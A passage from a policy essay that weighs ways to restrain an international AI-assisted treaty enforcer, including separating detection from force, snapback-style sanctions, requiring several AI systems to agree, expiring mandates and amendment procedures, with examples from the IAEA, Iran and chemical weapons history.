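The numbered argument's conclusion is therefore only partly right. A single member can restrain the IAEA by refusing to admit its inspectors, but could not restrain a strong enforcer alone. Several members together might, if they noticed the problem in time and none of the strongest changed sides. This safeguard is weak enough that other arrangements are worth considering.

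### Keep detection and force apart

One system could look for violations while a separate body held the power to act on them, which is how the IAEA and the Security Council divide the work. Rost rates this arrangement "strong" on accountability but "strained" on its capacity to correct a violation, because a Security Council veto can block action. These are one analyst's ratings, but the long delay over Iran's referral supports them.

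Delay is the main drawback. To limit it, the draft treaty on superintelligence gives an accused country 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. Even five days could be too long if the violation is a computer program that somebody can copy in minutes.

Baker and colleagues describe a way to design AI hardware so that a verifier would know about every licence but could not refuse one. A few of the inspected country's own chips would approve licences for the rest, and the verifier would monitor all communication with those few. If it found a violation, it would have to persuade somebody else to act. The country could still lose its licences if somebody sabotaged the approving chips, so it might need backups in highly secure places.

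The separation between the detector and the body that uses force may turn out to be a formality. If that body cannot check the detector's reports, or has no time to, it will act on all of them, and the detector will in effect control the use of force. Having the reports trigger force automatically would recreate the single enforcer that the members had tried to avoid.

### Leave force with the members

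Members could keep their own armies and promise to use them against violators. The draft treaty does this through "Protective Actions", which range from cyberattacks to military strikes on AI hardware. A country needs credible evidence and should normally try sanctions and other peaceful measures first. It must publish what it is attacking and when it will stop. The other members promise not to retaliate, and the Executive Council reviews the action afterwards.

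The draft creates no new army, so the members have nothing to lose control of. But the review is weak in the most important cases. The council would begin with only the United States and China and decide by consensus. The draft has no rule requiring either to step aside, so a ruling that an American strike was unjustified would seem to need America's vote.

Deterrence would also be uneven. A coalition could credibly threaten a small country, but few governments would bomb a nuclear-armed country over a disputed laboratory. This arrangement could not reliably stop the strongest violator. It may still be the best that governments will accept, since the draft concedes that no agreement can stop a country from taking whatever action it thinks its security requires.

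### Allow one sanction, agreed in advance

An enforcer that can impose only one penalty has little room to expand its powers. The UN resolution that endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included a mechanism close to this, called snapback. A participant in the deal could notify the Security Council that Iran was seriously breaking it. The old UN sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so the veto favored the accuser.

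Britain, France and Germany used snapback in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the following month over Russian and Chinese objections. Snapback was quick by diplomatic standards, and no ally of Iran could block it. But Russia and China refused to recognise the result, and Iran still kept inspectors out of the bombed sites. Once the only available penalty has been imposed, a government loses nothing more by continuing to refuse inspections.

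Governments can also easily plan around a fixed penalty. In the earlier example, a penalty of just over 12.5 deters a government that would gain 10 from cheating, but not one that would gain 20. Raising the penalty far enough to deter every government makes mistakes more harmful. The draft treaty mentions, but does not adopt, "mutual killswitches" that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's large chip clusters. This sanction would be fast and frightening, but it would also tempt each country to use it as the first move in a war over an unrelated dispute.

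### Make several systems agree

The principals could commission several AI systems from different developers and act only when enough of them agreed. Suppose each of three systems misses 10 percent of real violations and wrongly accuses 5 percent of innocent laboratories. If their errors are independent, the results are as follows:

| Agreement needed | Violations missed | Innocent laboratories accused |
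|---|---|---|
| One system, working alone | 10% | 5% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| All three | 27% | About 0.01% |

Requiring two of the three systems to agree produces fewer false accusations and misses fewer violators than relying on one system. Requiring all three to agree almost eliminates false accusations but lets more than a quarter of violators escape, which weakens deterrence. Either rule makes the enforcer wait for more than one system to finish.

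These figures depend heavily on the systems being independent of each other, which they might not be. Developers use similar methods and much of the same training text, so a forged record that fools one system could well fool the others. Using different kinds of evidence would probably help more than using systems from different developers. In the scheme Baker and colleagues propose, for example, a cheat who tampers with a chip's records could still be caught through power meters or whistleblowers.

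Several systems might also restrain each other. McMahon and Slantchev list rival armed forces among the usual remedies against coups. But if each system had weapons, a disagreement about evidence could turn into a battle. It seems safer to have several systems judge the evidence and let none of them act alone.

### Give the mandate an expiry date

If the enforcer's mandate has an expiry date, members must agree to keep it rather than agree to end it. Those who have lost confidence in the enforcer need only refuse to renew it, and a mistake in the rule does not last forever. The NPT began with a 25-year term, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely.

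An expiring mandate deters less near the end of its term, because a violator can prepare in secret and wait. The deadline also gives bargaining power to any government whose vote the others need for renewal. Snapback was due to expire in October 2025, which put pressure on the three European governments to use it before then. Renewals also fail sooner or later. If a framework needs renewing every ten years and has a 95 percent chance each time, it has only about a 60 percent chance of lasting a century.

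Expiry also restrains an enforcer only if it depends on something that actually runs out, such as permission to use its chips. If it does, expiry is the most useful of these arrangements for preventing lock-in. It works well for a framework that people want to reconsider but poorly for a permanent ban.

### A lawful way to change the rule

A framework without an expiry date needs some other way to correct mistakes. PolicyEd's *Why Do Some Democracies Survive While Others Fail?* summarises a point by the economic historian Douglass North and Barry Weingast, that a rule works very differently when a ruler can easily revise it than when he cannot. People who trust an enforcer because its mandate is narrow are relying on the procedure for changing that mandate.

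Any procedure for fixing a rule can also be used to expand it, as the OPCW's members showed in 2018. The draft treaty lets the Executive Council amend the agreement by consensus. Other countries can recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but they have no vote, so they could not stop an expansion that the United States and China agreed on.

Requiring every government's consent to any change would protect more people, but it risks preventing change altogether. The NPT's members have never amended it and have adapted it through review conferences instead. Even unanimous consent would not protect a religious minority that is unpopular in every country.

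American regulation of medical devices offers a partial solution. Rost praises an arrangement under which the Food and Drug Administration approves a plan for future changes to an AI device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without new authorisation, but any other change triggers a review. The founders of an AI enforcer could likewise let technical staff add new laboratory equipment to a list, but require all five principals to approve a new subject or power.

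They could also make it easier to remove a power than to add one, for instance by letting four of the five remove one. That would guard against mandate creep, but it would also let a government with three allies disarm the enforcer shortly before breaking the rule.

### A weapon nobody foresaw

In 1899 Germany and other governments agreed not to use projectiles whose sole object was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. In April 1915 German troops near Ypres opened thousands of cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas to the enemy. Germany's defenders pointed out that a cylinder is not a projectile. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poisonous "or other" gases, and governments spent decades arguing over whether this included tear gas.

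AI rules could become outdated faster. The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, but it cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After five years, a run just under the limit could produce a model that would have needed 243 times as much computing at the start. Banning only today's machine learning would also encourage researchers to look for methods outside the definition. The draft therefore lets its technical body revise the limits. In an emergency, the Director-General can change them at once, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it.

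In the model case, a treaty forbids any biological weapon that spreads from person to person. Suppose the treaty defines "biological" as living organisms and viruses. Twenty years later, chemists in one of the five principals' countries invent a particle that copies itself in human lungs and passes to other people through coughing. It contains no cells and no genes, so it is neither an organism nor a virus. They make it in a chemical plant that the treaty does not list.

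A strictly literal enforcer would do nothing. It has no data from the plant, and it would have to ignore any that a whistleblower sent, just as it ignores tax evasion. Every government would soon learn that the rule did not cover this way of killing people.

An enforcer that followed the rule's purpose would act, but it would have to decide what the purpose was. If the founders wanted to stop people from making contagious weapons, the rule covers the particle and little else changes. If they wanted to prevent deadly epidemics, the enforcer might also have a reason to act against a religious community that refuses vaccines. The rule's wording fits either purpose, and enforcing the second would destroy the pluralist framework the rule was supposed to protect.

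Better drafting would help. The founders could ban anything made to spread from person to person and cause harm, whatever it consists of, and keep a separate list of places to inspect routinely. The Chemical Weapons Convention combines a broad ban with a narrow list in much this way. The "person to person" wording would cover the particle, but not a weapon that spreads through wheat.

If the drafters still miss something, the system could report that it lies outside the rule but closely resembles what the rule forbids. Four of the five principals could then order the plant to close for thirty days, but a permanent ban would need all five. The country that owns the plant would presumably vote against a permanent ban, so the plant would reopen after the thirty days. Taking away that country's vote would prevent this, but it would also let four governments extend the rule over the fifth's objection.

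Letting the majority act only temporarily, and only against this one particle, seems less dangerous than allowing an epidemic. But the four governments would be tempted to renew the order every month. After a few years of renewals, the enforcer would have a permanent power that the five never agreed to give it.
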